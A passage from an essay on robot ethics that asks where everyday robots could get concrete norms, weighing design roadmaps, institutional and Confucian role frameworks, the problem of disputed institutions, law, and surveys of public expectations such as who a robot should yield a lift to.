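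Araiza-Illan and colleagues also set out detailed duties for manufacturers. An independent organisation should check a prototype through seven procedures, which include inspecting it, testing it in normal and abnormal conditions, examining its circuit diagrams and software, and reviewing the risk assessment. These checks concern safety, function and reliability, and none is specifically about whether the robot treats people acceptably. The paper lists testbeds for ethical harms among the remaining gaps.

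### Rules for the robot's own conduct

Boden and colleagues call their principles rules for "robotics (not robots)", but some of the duties they place on designers amount to rules for how robots behave. If designers may not exploit vulnerable users with fake emotions, a companion robot should not plead with its lonely owner to buy it an upgrade. They also deleted a phrase that would have allowed manufacturers to give robots "self-defence" capabilities. A delivery robot is therefore not allowed to give an electric shock to somebody who tries to steal it.

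The 2025 roadmap also recommends that a robot signal or say what it is going to do next, on the view that this often works better than conveying its intentions through carefully planned movements. It also favours letting people ask a robot why it did something and get a clear and truthful answer. Care robots, according to the roadmap, must respect dignity by acknowledging people as vulnerable beings with needs, autonomy and rationality. This demand on the robot's conduct is hard to turn into an action, because a robot could acknowledge a resident's autonomy by keeping her secret or acknowledge her needs by reporting it.

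Predictability is an example of how soon such rules need exceptions. People usually want to know what a robot will do, but the paper points out that a completely predictable robot could be easier to abuse in public spaces. If everyone on the pavement knows that the robot always stops, teenagers can trap it by standing around it. The paper leaves designers to decide how predictable the robot should be to each group of people.

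One of their technical examples suggests another possible rule, that a robot should slow down or call a person when it is unsure. Suppose a vehicle can use either of two systems to work out its position. One is right 99% of the time but never detects its errors, while the other is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors. The more accurate system gives a wrong position without warning 1% of the time, and the less accurate one only 0.1% of the time (1% of 10%). They consider the less accurate system far more useful for many purposes. The rule is good advice for robots generally, but losing track of one's position is much easier to detect than misjudging a resident's request.

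The most specific conduct rules are for RoboTed, a robot teddy bear. It should never say "I like you", should make a crawling sound as it moves so that nobody trips over it, and might announce that it needs to sleep when a child has played for too long. Winfield and Winkle could be this specific because they were assessing one robot with known functions, used by a child at home. They took the method and some of the hazards from BS 8611 but had to work out the rules themselves.

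Nineteen years after the workshop in Genoa, Araiza-Illan and colleagues listed "norms for robots acting in the 'real world'" as a gap for social scientists and designers to fill, and placed it among the less urgent gaps.

### What the documents settle in the two cases

| Document | Refused medicine | Narrow pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Fukuoka declaration, in Veruggio | Settled: the robot should help her physically and psychologically. Open: whether silence or reporting helps her more. | Settled: robots and people should coexist as partners. Open: everything practical. |
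| EURON roadmap, Veruggio | Settled: consent, confidentiality and benefit all matter. Open: which of them prevails. | Settled: little beyond general principles; identification numbers and logs are proposals for further study. Open: who gives way. |
| UK principles, Boden and colleagues | Settled: designers must weigh monitoring against her privacy and her right to refuse. Open: the result. | Settled: the robot must be safe, and people should be able to find out who is responsible for it. Open: who gives way. |
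| BS 8611, BSI | Settled: designers should look for psychological and social harms. Open: whether silence or reporting does more harm. | Settled: designers should consider more than collisions. Open: which manoeuvre is best. |
| 2017 resolution, European Parliament | Settled: engineers should respect both her choice and her interests. Open: what to do when these conflict. | Settled: Europe needs civil law rules for robots. Open: who gives way. |
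| IEEE 7007, IEEE | Settled: a vocabulary for stating a reporting norm. Open: the norm. | Settled: a vocabulary for stating a right of way. Open: who has it. |
| 2025 roadmap, Araiza-Illan and colleagues | Settled: privacy, autonomy, dignity and safety all count. Open: their order. | Settled: the safety of people with mobility problems counts, and the robot should signal its next move. Open: what that move should be. |

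Under the British principles, the robot should not lie to the resident about what it passes on, whatever the home decides about reporting. The table leaves out this part of her case. Boden and colleagues want anyone who interacts with a robot to be able to find out what it really is, and perhaps what its makers built it to do. A robot that promised to keep her secret while sending a report to the nurse would clearly go against the spirit of this.

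Their rule on compliance with existing law could settle more questions, but only those the law already answers. If a country's law specifies who may be told that someone has refused medicine, or who has priority on a pavement, the robot's designers have to follow it.

### Assigning responsibility instead of scripting behaviour

One could object that the two cases are an unfair test of these documents. Veruggio states that his subject is the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, not an artificial ethics for robots. Araiza-Illan and colleagues likewise say that responsible robotics is about human responsibility. On this view, a roadmap is meant to establish who is responsible for a robot, and those people then decide how it should behave.

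There are good reasons for this. A robot cannot pay compensation or feel ashamed, and a company that blames its machine is avoiding the question. In Trondheim, for example, people decided that the robots would have priority for the lifts. General documents also have to cover everything from vacuum cleaners to underwater vehicles. Detailed rules that suited a hospital corridor would probably be wrong for a pavement, and people on site can correct their own rules much faster than an international committee can.

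But responsible people still need to know what to do. If the care home's manager has the robot keep quiet and the resident becomes seriously ill, her daughter may complain. If the manager has it report instead, the resident may complain that the robot betrayed her. The documents help to identify the manager as the person who must answer either complaint. But they do not help to decide whether the complaint is justified, and holding someone to account requires some standard for judging what they did.

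Drafters can both assign responsibility and regulate behaviour. Under traffic law, drivers are responsible for their cars and must also keep to one side of the road and give way when required. This doesn't make the car a moral agent. A rule that delivery robots must back up for wheelchair users would likewise govern the robot's conduct without treating it as a moral agent, and its operator would be answerable for any breach.

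Some of the seminar's participants seem to accept that a robot's conduct matters too. In a talk included by Fisher and colleagues, Michael Fisher distinguished the responsible development of robots from the responsibility that robots themselves have once they become autonomous. Beebee said that robots, like humans, act in local situations and need to behave well in general. Her claim does not depend on robots having responsibilities of their own.

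The defence therefore justifies leaving conduct rules out of a general roadmap, but a designer still needs more guidance than the roadmap gives. Whoever is responsible must still decide a great deal, including how much weight to give a resident's privacy. A nurse who received the same request would not have to decide this alone, because she could consult her profession's code and the home's procedure for refused medicines, which is far more likely to cover who should be told.

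## Institutions as a source of norms, and why few are undisputed

Suppose the care home's procedure for refused medicine is to offer the tablets again after half an hour, record a second refusal and tell the doctor on duty. A nurse who follows it does not have to weigh the resident's autonomy against the resident's health. Because the home has attached the duty to the nurse's role, a colleague with a different religion and different politics can follow the same procedure, and the two can work together without discussing moral philosophy.

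Robot designers would also like to rely on institutional norms. If institutions already tell porters, visitors and pedestrians how to behave, a robot could follow the norms of whichever role it fills, and its designers would not have to decide which moral theory is true.

### From robot teams to robots among people

The idea began as a way to coordinate robots. Silva and Lima (2007), in *Institutional Robotics*, proposed controlling a group of robots through a network of institutions, a concept borrowed from economics. Many roboticists preferred to give each robot a few simple rules for dealing with its neighbours and let useful group behaviour emerge, but Silva and Lima thought this would sometimes fail. They pointed to simulations in which players repeatedly pick one of 16 colours without consulting each other. When the reward depends only on how many players picked the same colour, they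 soon converge on one. When the reward for colour 16 is also 16 times that for colour 1, and the players don't know it, the group is likely to get stuck on whichever colour was most popular early on. A player who found out about colour 16 would gain nothing by switching alone, so the group needs a way to agree on a joint strategy.

Their notion of an institution is very wide. It includes organisations, conventions and roles, but also a wall that keeps robots out of the building next door. Often a physical object and a rule guide behaviour together. The island in the middle of a roundabout forces drivers to slow down and turn, and traffic regulations specify which way to go round. A role depends on other people's permission. A priest can marry two people because the community treats him as a priest and treats the couple as married afterwards.

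In a later paper, also called *Institutional Robotics*, Silva, Pereira and Lima (2015) simulated small robots that carried items between two rooms through a corridor too narrow for two to pass. When two robots met head-on, they moved to opposite ends of the corridor and became "traffic regulators". Each sent "stop" and "go" messages, which the other robots passed back down the line. An orderly queue formed because every robot's software made it obey the regulators. People in a hospital corridor are not programmed to obey a robot, and some may question its authority to direct them.

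The researchers want robots that people can deal with naturally, without learning special techniques, according to the Institute for Systems and Robotics' project page, *Institutional Robotics*. To make this possible, the robots have to recognise the rules, signs, routines and roles that people already recognise.

### A robot in the pharmacy queue

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, gave the idea an exact form that software can check. They define an institution as a tuple (an ordered list) of four sets:

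I = ⟨Artifacts, Roles, Actions, Norms⟩

In football, the artifacts include the ball and the goals, the roles include goalkeeper and referee, and the actions include attacking and defending. Norms link these elements. An obligation norm requires a role to perform an action, such as must(goalkeeper, defend, own goal). A modal norm specifies where, how or in what order an action is performed, such as inside(player, play, football field). A cardinality norm sets the minimum and maximum number of agents in each role.

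Nothing in this definition mentions a particular ball or person. A *grounding* connects the institution to a concrete setting by matching roles to agents, actions to behaviours and artifacts to physical objects. Children in a meadow ground football when they decide which two trees are the goalposts and which child keeps goal. A robot tournament can ground the same institution in machines. (The paper's word for the concrete setting is "domain", a much narrower sense than a field of activity such as residential care.)

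Tomic and colleagues use the example of a sale in which a humanoid robot pays cash for a battery. A queue at a hospital pharmacy can have the same structure. For example, Ana, an outpatient, might be waiting at the counter when a ward robot arrives to fetch a box of medicines from Ben, the pharmacist.

| | The queue as an institution | This counter |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | earlier customer; later customer; server | Ana; the robot; Ben |
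| Actions | wait; collect; serve | stand still; pick up or open a drawer; hand over |
| Artifacts | waiting place; goods | a yellow strip on the floor; Ana's tablets and the ward's box |

The norms could be:

- must(later customer, wait, waiting place);
- must(later customer, collect, goods);
- must(server, serve, later customer);
- at(later customer, wait, waiting place);
- before((earlier customer, collect, goods), (later customer, collect, goods));
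- exactly one agent in each role.

The software first checks whether the grounding is *admissible*, meaning that each role has the right number of agents and each agent can do what its obligations require. The robot has no hands, but the grounding lets opening its drawer for the box count as collecting it. This use of "counts as" comes from the philosopher John Searle's analysis of institutions, in which a piece of paper, for example, counts as money. If only a nurse on the ward could unlock the drawer, the robot could not collect anything and the grounding would be inadmissible.

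A *trajectory* is a record of the state of the setting at every moment. The meaning of a norm n is the set of trajectories that satisfy it, written M(n). For the "before" norm, this set contains every trajectory in which Ana, if she collects, does so before the robot. A trajectory τ *adheres* to the institution if τ ∈ M(n) for every norm n.

A trajectory adheres if the robot waits on the yellow strip at moment 1, Ana takes her tablets at moment 2 and the robot collects its box at moment 3. If the robot waits at moment 1 but drives past Ana and collects the box at moment 2, it satisfies every norm except "before", and the check fails. Tomic and colleagues turn the check into a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard type of problem in which software looks for values that meet a set of conditions simultaneously. A planning program can use the same conditions to produce a trajectory that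 adheres. If Ana gives up and goes home, she leaves the institution, and the software only has to change who fills which role.

Writing the norms down shows how much people leave unsaid. The norms as written would let the robot drive off with Ana's tablets, because the tablets and the box both count as goods. To prevent this, a designer would have to split "goods" into two artifacts, one for each customer.

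Tomic and colleagues tried their framework on a children's game. One player runs between letters marked on the floor and says a word beginning with each, while another tries to catch the runner. They had two robots play it, then replaced the running robot with a child by changing only the assignment of roles. This is good evidence that one set of norms can work for different mixes of people and robots. The researchers did not test whether anyone found the robots' behaviour acceptable.

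The model also gives each agent only one role, but the robot at the pharmacy is both a customer in the queue and a porter for its ward. If the ward needs the box for a patient who has stopped breathing, the hospital's rules may require the robot to go straight to the counter, while the queue's rules require it to wait. Tomic and colleagues leave such overlaps to later work, giving the example of a child playing a game at school who still has to follow the school's rules.

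More fundamentally, the software relies on somebody to supply the norms. It can check that a robot waited its turn, but not whether ward robots should queue with patients at all.

### Duties that come from relationships

Confucian role ethics offers a fuller account of where a role's duties come from. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) explain in *Confucian Robot Ethics* that, on this view, people are born into a web of relationships, each of which prescribes responsibilities. A father learns to be a good father mostly by dealing with his daughter, not by reading books. People express their virtues through *li*, the rituals and forms of propriety that a culture has inherited and widely accepts as moral.

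Zhu and colleagues take up three principles that the philosopher JeeLoo Liu proposed for robots. First, a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. Second, it should not cause people the highest displeasure when it has other options. Third, it must help people become morally better, unless this would break one of the other principles, and it must refuse to help with projects that bring out their evil qualities. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a robot whose relationship with someone resembles a trusting friendship might be justified in rebuking that person. *The Confucian Matador* (Williams, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies Confucian ethics to how a robot should reason as well as to what it should say and do.

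Part of this already runs as software. Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, write a role norm in this form:

context ∧ relationship(i, j, role of i, role of j) ⇒ an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden

Their example is that a teacher should not give a student answers during an exam. When a student asks the robot for an answer, the program searches its list for norms that forbid the action and apply to the current context and relationship. The robot can then explain its refusal, for instance by saying that the person is its student and a good teacher does not hand out answers. The researchers showed 120 people videos of a robot refusing requests in an office, an exam room, a machine shop and a conference room. They concluded that a robot needs a nuanced understanding of the person it is talking to for its explanation to work well. *Comparing Norm-Based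 and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, by Wen, Kim and colleagues, reports four further experiments with 316 people, which found signs that appeals to roles work better when people have a chance to reflect on ethical principles.

These experiments address how a robot should talk about its role but leave open who decides what the role includes. Liu's first principle depends heavily on that decision. The Trondheim robots fulfilled their assigned role even when they took a lift away from a patient. *Li* would correct such a mistake in a community that agreed on how porters should treat the sick. If residents, carers and relatives disagree about what a good carer does, a robot told to act like one has no agreed standard to follow.

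### The argument from disputed institutions

A sceptic can turn this difficulty into a general argument:

1. An everyday robot needs determinate norms, meaning norms definite enough to pick out what it should do.
2. An institution supplies such norms with authority only if the people affected accept its purpose and rules.
3. In modern societies, people dispute the purposes of most institutions.
4. So few institutions can supply a robot's norms with authority.

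Most engineers would agree that a robot needs specific norms. At a lift door it has to enter or wait, and "respect dignity" is too vague to settle which it should do. The robot could ask a person, but then it would need a norm about when to ask.

The demand for acceptance is more controversial. A hospital owns its lifts, and its managers can order staff to make way for robots without asking anyone's opinion. But ownership and employment contracts only explain why the staff comply. They don't give the patient a reason to think the robot should have had the lift, and a bystander on a pavement has no contract with the robot's owner.

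Searle's theory seems to support the sceptic, since it holds that institutions exist through collective recognition. As Silva and colleagues summarise it, people who recognise an institution accept obligations and permissions that give them reasons to act whatever they happen to want. But recognition in this sense can be grudging. A tenant who thinks private landlords are unjust still knows whose flat it is and pays the rent. Searle explains how an institution can exist and function, while the sceptic asks whether its norms have a claim on the people under them, which takes more than grudging recognition. (Acceptance may not be enough either, because everybody can accept a norm that is unfair to some of them.)

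The claim that people dispute the purposes of most institutions is about society, and three well-known theories offer it support of different kinds.

The sociologist Max Weber described a conflict between "value spheres", such as religion, politics, art and the economy, in his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation" and in his writings on religion. Each sphere has its own standards, and he held that science cannot settle the conflict. A hospital belongs to several spheres at once, since it heals people, keeps to a budget and does research. A robot that saves a porter an hour helps the budget even if it leaves a patient waiting in the basement. But Weber's account does not show that people dispute what hospitals are for, because someone could accept all of it and still hold that healing comes first inside a hospital. Michael Walzer later built a theory of justice on keeping such spheres apart.

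John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), argued that free institutions lead reasonable people to hold different religious, philosophical and moral doctrines. He attributed this "reasonable pluralism" to complicated evidence on hard questions, differences in how people weigh it, and differences in their experience, rather than to selfishness or stupidity. If he is right, robot designers cannot expect careful thought to end disagreement about dignity or the good life. Yet Rawls also believed that people with different doctrines could support the same basic political arrangements, each for their own reasons. His argument therefore supports the sceptic's claim that people disagree deeply about values, but not the further claim that this disagreement extends to every institution.

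The most useful support comes from the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot. In *On Justification* (1991 in French), they described six standards of worth to which people appeal when they argue about what is fair, and at least four of them could come up in the pharmacy queue:

- By the industrial standard, which rewards efficiency, the robot should go first because its box serves 20 patients.
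- By the civic standard, which treats people as equal citizens, everyone takes their turn and the robot can wait too.
- By the domestic standard, which respects age and personal ties, the frailest old man in the line should go ahead of everybody.
- By the market standard, people who pay for fast collection should get it.

People standing in the same line for the same purpose can still dispute a rule. Boltanski and Thévenot described how people reach compromises between different standards, such as a separate hatch for ward deliveries. They based their scheme on classic works of political philosophy and modern business handbooks. These sources show which arguments are available, but not how many people in a given hospital would make each one.

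### What confidence surveys can show

Gallup regularly asks American adults how much confidence they have in various institutions. In 2024, 51% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in the police, 36% in the medical system and 29% in the public schools. A sceptic might take these figures as proof that most people reject the medical system and the schools.

Low confidence in an institution is weak evidence that people reject its purpose. Someone who has "very little" confidence in the medical system may still believe firmly that it should heal people, and be angry that it charges too much or makes them wait. Confidence can also change much faster than beliefs about what an institution is for. Gallup's figure for confidence in the police rose by eight points between 2023 and 2024, but it is unlikely that one American in twelve changed their mind that year about whether there should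 be police.

The survey questions are also too broad for a robot's designers. They cover the medical system as a whole rather than a particular hospital, and people often think better of their own doctor or their child's school than of the national system. Even a high score would not help much, because a patient with complete confidence in her hospital may still object when its robot tells her visitors why she is there. To test the sceptic's claim, survey researchers would have to ask the people who use a particular place what it is for, which of its rules they accept and who they think should decide.

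### Six institutions compared

People can dispute an institution's purpose, its rules or the authority of those who run it, and they may dispute one while accepting the others. The judgements below are rough and would differ between countries.

| Institution | Purpose | Rules | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | Hardly disputed | Taking turns accepted; exceptions disputed | Little to dispute, as the people waiting enforce the rules |
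| Road traffic | Safe movement accepted; sharing of street space disputed | Driving on one side accepted; speed limits and parking disputed | Mostly accepted |
| Hospital | Healing accepted; its weight against cost disputed | Hygiene accepted; privacy and priority disputed | Disputed between staff, patients and relatives |
| School | Disputed: knowledge, character, jobs or citizenship | Often disputed, for example on discipline and telephones | Disputed between teachers, parents and the state |
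| Family home | Different in each household | Mostly unwritten; often disputed within the family | Disputed between partners and generations |
| Police patrol | Public safety accepted; whose safety, and from what, disputed | Disputed, especially stops and searches | Clear in law; disputed in some neighbourhoods |

The queue comes closest to an undisputed institution, one whose purpose and rules nearly everyone affected accepts. Taking turns delays each person by only a few minutes, whatever their religion and whatever they want from the counter. Even so, a robot that knew only the basic rule would do badly when someone asked to go ahead because her child was about to be sick.

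Road traffic shows that one institution can contain both settled and disputed norms. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, points out that before the early 20th century people could drive anywhere on the road, which would have forced everyone to go slowly and still led to jams and accidents. A norm of driving on the right makes travel safer and faster for everybody. Hardly anyone has a reason to resist it, because the choice of side is only a convention. By contrast, somebody loses whenever a city turns parking spaces into a cycle lane. Kuipers adds that a self-driving car should go beyond traffic law and behave courteously, for example by taking turns and signalling its intentions to pedestrians. He notes that social norms vary by society, so robots' behaviour will have to vary too.

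Nearly everybody in a hospital agrees on its main purpose, but this does not settle what a robot should do. A patient and her son may both want her to get well but disagree about whether he should hear her test results. In hospitals, disputes over rules and authority are likely to cause a robot more trouble than the disputes over purposes on which the sceptic's argument concentrates.

Schools and police patrols fit the sceptic's description better. A classroom robot that reports every whispered answer suits parents who want discipline but offends those who want children to help each other. A patrol robot that films a street corner may reassure the shopkeeper and worry the teenagers who meet there. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, Asaro (2006) names police, military and medical decisions as the obvious sources of moral dilemmas for robots. The sceptic's doubts therefore apply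 to some of the jobs where a robot would most need guidance.

A family home can set its own norms without the whole country's agreement. If the members of a household agree on when the cleaning robot may enter a bedroom, it hardly matters what the neighbours do. A robot programmed at the factory around one idea of family life will suit some households and annoy others. When an elderly mother and the daughter who pays for the robot disagree, outside institutions may not have settled which of them it should obey.

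### Agreement on conduct without agreement on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers one reply to the sceptic in "Incompletely Theorized Agreements" (1995). He observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case. Judges, for example, frequently reach the same verdict on modest grounds without settling what justice is. This saves time, and nobody has to give up their deepest beliefs.

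Care homes constantly rely on agreements in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. Suppose everyone accepts that a robot should knock before it enters a resident's room. The resident sees this as respect for her home, and a devout relative sees it as a matter of modesty. The manager wants fewer complaints, and the carer has learned that startled people sometimes fall. None of them needs to persuade the others, and the robot can follow the rule without being given a reason for it.

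This refutes the sceptic's second premise as stated. People can accept a rule, and have good reason to follow it, without accepting the institution's purpose or even agreeing on what it is. A designer should therefore look for agreement on conduct before trying to settle what care is for. There are probably many more such rules than undisputed institutions.

The reply works less well when circumstances change. A robot might knock one evening and get no answer. If the rule is there to respect the resident's home, the robot should come back later. If it is there to prevent falls, the robot should go in, because she may already be on the floor. People who agreed on the knock for different reasons would now disagree about what to do next. They could talk it over if they were there, but a robot on its own follows whatever its designers foresaw.

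The reply also doesn't help when people disagree about the conduct itself. The resident wants the robot to keep quiet about the tablets she refused, and her daughter wants it to report the refusal, so they share no rule. Sunstein also noticed the opposite kind of agreement, in which people endorse an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires. The robotics roadmaps that endorse dignity and privacy rest largely on this kind of agreement, which is easier to reach but much less useful to a programmer.

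### Law in place of agreement

Like the sceptic, Asaro starts from moral disagreement. He writes that no moral theory has won general agreement and that people widely share only a handful of moral norms, so he concludes that robot ethics should begin with law. Courts usually do a fairly good job of settling who is responsible for a harm, even though philosophers have not settled what moral agency is. Lawyers also have long experience with cases where responsibility is hard to assign, such as harm done by corporations. Asaro expects legal requirements to be the first thing that compels engineers to build ethical robots.

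Law also helps a robot's designers because a legal norm can have authority even where people dispute it, a possibility the sceptic's argument does not account for. For example, people who voted against a speed limit usually accept that the authority had the right to set it, and that they can campaign to change it.

The case for taking norms from law is strongest where the law is detailed, as in road traffic. Asaro thinks an automated driver that obeys traffic laws needs no particular ethical theory, and he presumes that legislators have written these laws so that they do not directly conflict. Law also sets limits in other domains. If a statute forbids the pharmacy from telling visitors what medicine a patient takes, the robot must not tell them, however curious they are and whatever the ward's custom.

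Most everyday conduct falls well within those limits. A statute is unlikely to cover whether a ward robot should stand behind Ana. Under broad legal standards, such as a duty to take reasonable care, someone still has to decide what is reasonable at a lift door. Asaro's argument is also mainly about who should answer for harm, so, like the roadmaps, it leaves largely open how the robot itself should behave.

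Asaro imagines a hospital robot that dispenses medicines on a "first-come, first-served" basis. During an epidemic, when a drug runs short, the hospital may want the robot to compare how badly each patient needs it. Reasonable people disagree about what is fair in such a case. Asaro argues that if designers simply build in the hospital's existing policy, they enforce the morality of that policy through the robot. He wants people to be able to challenge it as they would any other policy, and to hold both the institution and the robot's maker accountable for it. Law can help secure this right of challenge, but someone still has to write the first policy.

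### Institutions that work while people argue

Disputed institutions still function. Parents have argued for generations about what schools are for, yet children still attend and teachers know which lesson comes first. Silva and colleagues cite a distinction by the economist Elinor Ostrom that helps to explain this. Ostrom observed that many rules exist only on paper, and that the ones that matter are the working rules, which people actually use, monitor and enforce. A robot could follow the working rules of its ward without having to resolve disputes about the purpose of medicine.

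For routine tasks, a hospital robot can reasonably take its norms from the institution. It can learn where trolleys may stand, which doors stay shut at night and when the ward should be quiet. If it had to wait for agreement on health policy, it could not do basic work such as delivering towels.

Disputed institutions work partly because the people in them use their judgement. A nurse who thinks a visiting rule is too harsh lets a husband stay another ten minutes. A teacher ignores a pupil's phone when the pupil's mother is in hospital. These small exceptions, many of them unrecorded, prevent fights between people who disagree about the rule. A robot that enforces the written rule every time could turn a tolerated disagreement into an open conflict, and one software update could do this on every ward at once.

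An institution's rules also protect the people who apply them. Asaro observes that the rules let people deflect criticism by pointing out that they are only following them, and relieve some of the burden of acting against their own judgement. Deflecting criticism is even easier with a robot, because nearby staff can truthfully say they did not program it.

Smooth operation also does not show that the people affected have accepted the rules. The Trondheim robots' priority in using the lifts was a working rule in Ostrom's sense, even though the nurse who had to give way had good reason to object to it.

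## Popular expectations as a source of norms

Before it switched its robots on, St. Olavs Hospital could have asked nurses and patients who should get priority for the lift. A designer can take norms directly from the people affected if they have expectations and are willing to reveal them, even if there is no institution that everybody accepts.

In 2018, Rolf, Crook and Steil turned this idea into a research programme in *From social interaction to ethical AI*. They objected that people debating robot ethics held machines to the highest moral standards in dilemmas on which humans cannot agree. They proposed that a robot should instead learn what people in its social setting accept, without seeking a universal ethical standard.

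The robot would learn from social rewards, such as a smile or a word of thanks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn it points. Rolf and colleagues think this method is too limited for learning from social rewards, and suggest giving the robot something like "needs" to connect rewards with longer-term goals. For example, a robot with a need for approval might respond to scowls at one lift by adopting the goal of waiting its turn, and pursue that goal in unfamiliar buildings.

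However, people's reactions mostly show what they tolerate. If the nurse in the basement waited without complaint, a robot that learned from her reaction would treat taking the lift as acceptable. Other researchers have therefore asked people directly. General opinion surveys are of limited use here because they do not identify the specific norms a robot needs to follow, such as when it may take a lift. The World Economic Forum's *How can we design social robots in the most ethical and equitable way?* (2026) reports that a large survey in Dubai found greater acceptance of useful and humanlike robots, and recommends that designs reflect local social norms.

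### Eight people and a lift

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked about exactly this situation. A robot delivering mail meets a person, and they cannot share the lift. The researchers varied whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was already inside or still waiting, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair. This gave twelve scenarios. For each one, respondents ranked four actions:

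- let the person go first;
- stand by the lift and do nothing;
- ask the person to get out, then take the lift;
- explain that the errand is urgent and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

In Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), AJung Moon reports that only eight people answered questions about how a robot delivering mail should behave towards a person. When the mail was not urgent, they thought the robot should let the person go first, and rated refusing to yield as the worst option. When the mail was urgent, they wanted the robot to talk to the person, and rated doing nothing as the worst option.

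The person's state changed neither the best nor the worst answer. A robot carrying ordinary mail gives way to an office worker with free hands just as it does to a wheelchair user. Under this rule, a robot carrying linen in Trondheim would have let the nurse and her patient stay in the lift. A robot carrying urgent mail asks everyone the same question. But the office worker can take the stairs, while a wheelchair user already inside would have to reverse out and wait. The question itself may put pressure on her. Moon remarks that such a person may not feel obliged to leave for another human, let alone a robot.

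Talking also postpones the decision, because if the wheelchair user replies that she is in a hurry too, the robot still has to give way or insist. The survey had no question about which it should do.

The team used the rankings to train a PR2, a research robot with two arms. The learning program tried different actions in each scenario, with the largest reward for the respondents' favourite and the largest penalty for their least favourite, until it reliably picked the favourite. The robot learned to ask when the mail is urgent and yield otherwise. Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* told readers that their answers would directly affect how a robot behaves. This was true, but it gave eight people a great deal of influence. Even unanimous answers from a random sample of eight would be compatible with about a third of the population disagreeing.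 Moon called it a pilot study, and it works as a demonstration of the method.

### Emma's drink

The initiative's later poll drew 325 responses. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes Emma, who is 68, addicted to alcohol and too frail to fetch things herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. In a parallel case, Jack, a severely obese man who has had a stroke, asks for junk food.

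In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it. Fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it. Almost half of those who said a patient's own robot should always obey said it should never obey if it belonged to someone else. Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

The even split is consistent with the other answers, although Robohub presents it as a contrast. Half the respondents think ownership matters, so it is unsurprising that more than a quarter changed their answer when the owner changed. The split is a bigger problem for a designer, who cannot program a robot to follow both views.

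Ownership probably should not matter so much either. Someone who can walk to the fridge doesn't need its owner to approve of her drinking. Emma depends on the robot for things that other people do with their own hands, no matter who paid for it. Some of the comments were more useful than the votes. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. Another suggested that the patient and doctor program it together, which would at least give Emma a say at a time when she was not asking for a drink.

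### Chinese and American answers

*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) used a much larger sample. The researchers recruited people online, paid each a dollar, and kept 301 American and 435 Chinese responses that were valid. Everyone read 15 scenarios about a household robot and rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers varied details, such as whether a guest's allergy was slight or severe, and published results for six scenarios. The table gives mean ratings from four of them.

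| Situation | Action | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dinner guest may be allergic to a dish | Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |
| | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| A pipe bursts or a fire starts while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| Somebody asks about an outfit | Judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 |
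| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

The allergy case shows the largest difference, although both groups most favoured telling only the owner, an option that the table leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest that people in Asian countries treat food allergies less seriously because such allergies are less common there. If so, the difference partly reflects how dangerous people believe allergies are, and the robot should go by the medical facts, because a severe allergy is equally dangerous in any country.

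These results are weak grounds for selling robots with separate Chinese and American settings. Country accounted for 39% of the variation in ratings of doing nothing about the allergy, but only 1.5% to 10% for the other actions on which the two groups differed. People within each country disagreed far more than the averages suggest. Some of the gap between countries may also have nothing to do with culture, because the Americans were on average almost ten years older and nearly two thirds of the Chinese respondents were women.

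The wording of the options is also a problem. In one scenario, somebody walks towards the robot on the wrong side of a hallway. Two of the three options have the robot move to the left, one to keep the person safe and the other to accommodate them. Someone in the hallway would see the same movement in both, but Americans rated the accommodating version higher than the Chinese did. The ratings therefore partly measure how much people like the stated reason for the movement.

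The respondents also answered as the robot's owners. For an accident for which the owner may be responsible, they preferred a robot that gives evidence only on the owner's instruction (5.40) to one that always tells the truth (4.71). The person injured in the accident would probably disagree, and many of the respondents might too if they had imagined being that person.

### Teaching norms from a first draft

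Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, use people's answers as a first draft, which people then correct. They write a norm as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f records how strongly people demand or forbid the action, and P how far they actually comply. On one version of the scale, D_f runs from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription.

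The researchers studied how norms depend on context by showing 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a cave and a restaurant. Participants had 60 seconds per picture to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers then compared the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight places. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A robot that moves from the corridor into a patient's room may therefore need an almost entirely new list of things to do, while more of the prohibitions stay the same.

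In another study, 100 people saw a place and a series of actions, and judged whether each action was prescribed or prohibited there. They recognised the prescriptions for that place almost unanimously, but also accepted prescriptions taken from other places about half the time. Some of those prescriptions may apply in both places. Even so, a designer who shows people a ready-made list will probably end up with more norms than one who lets them write their own.

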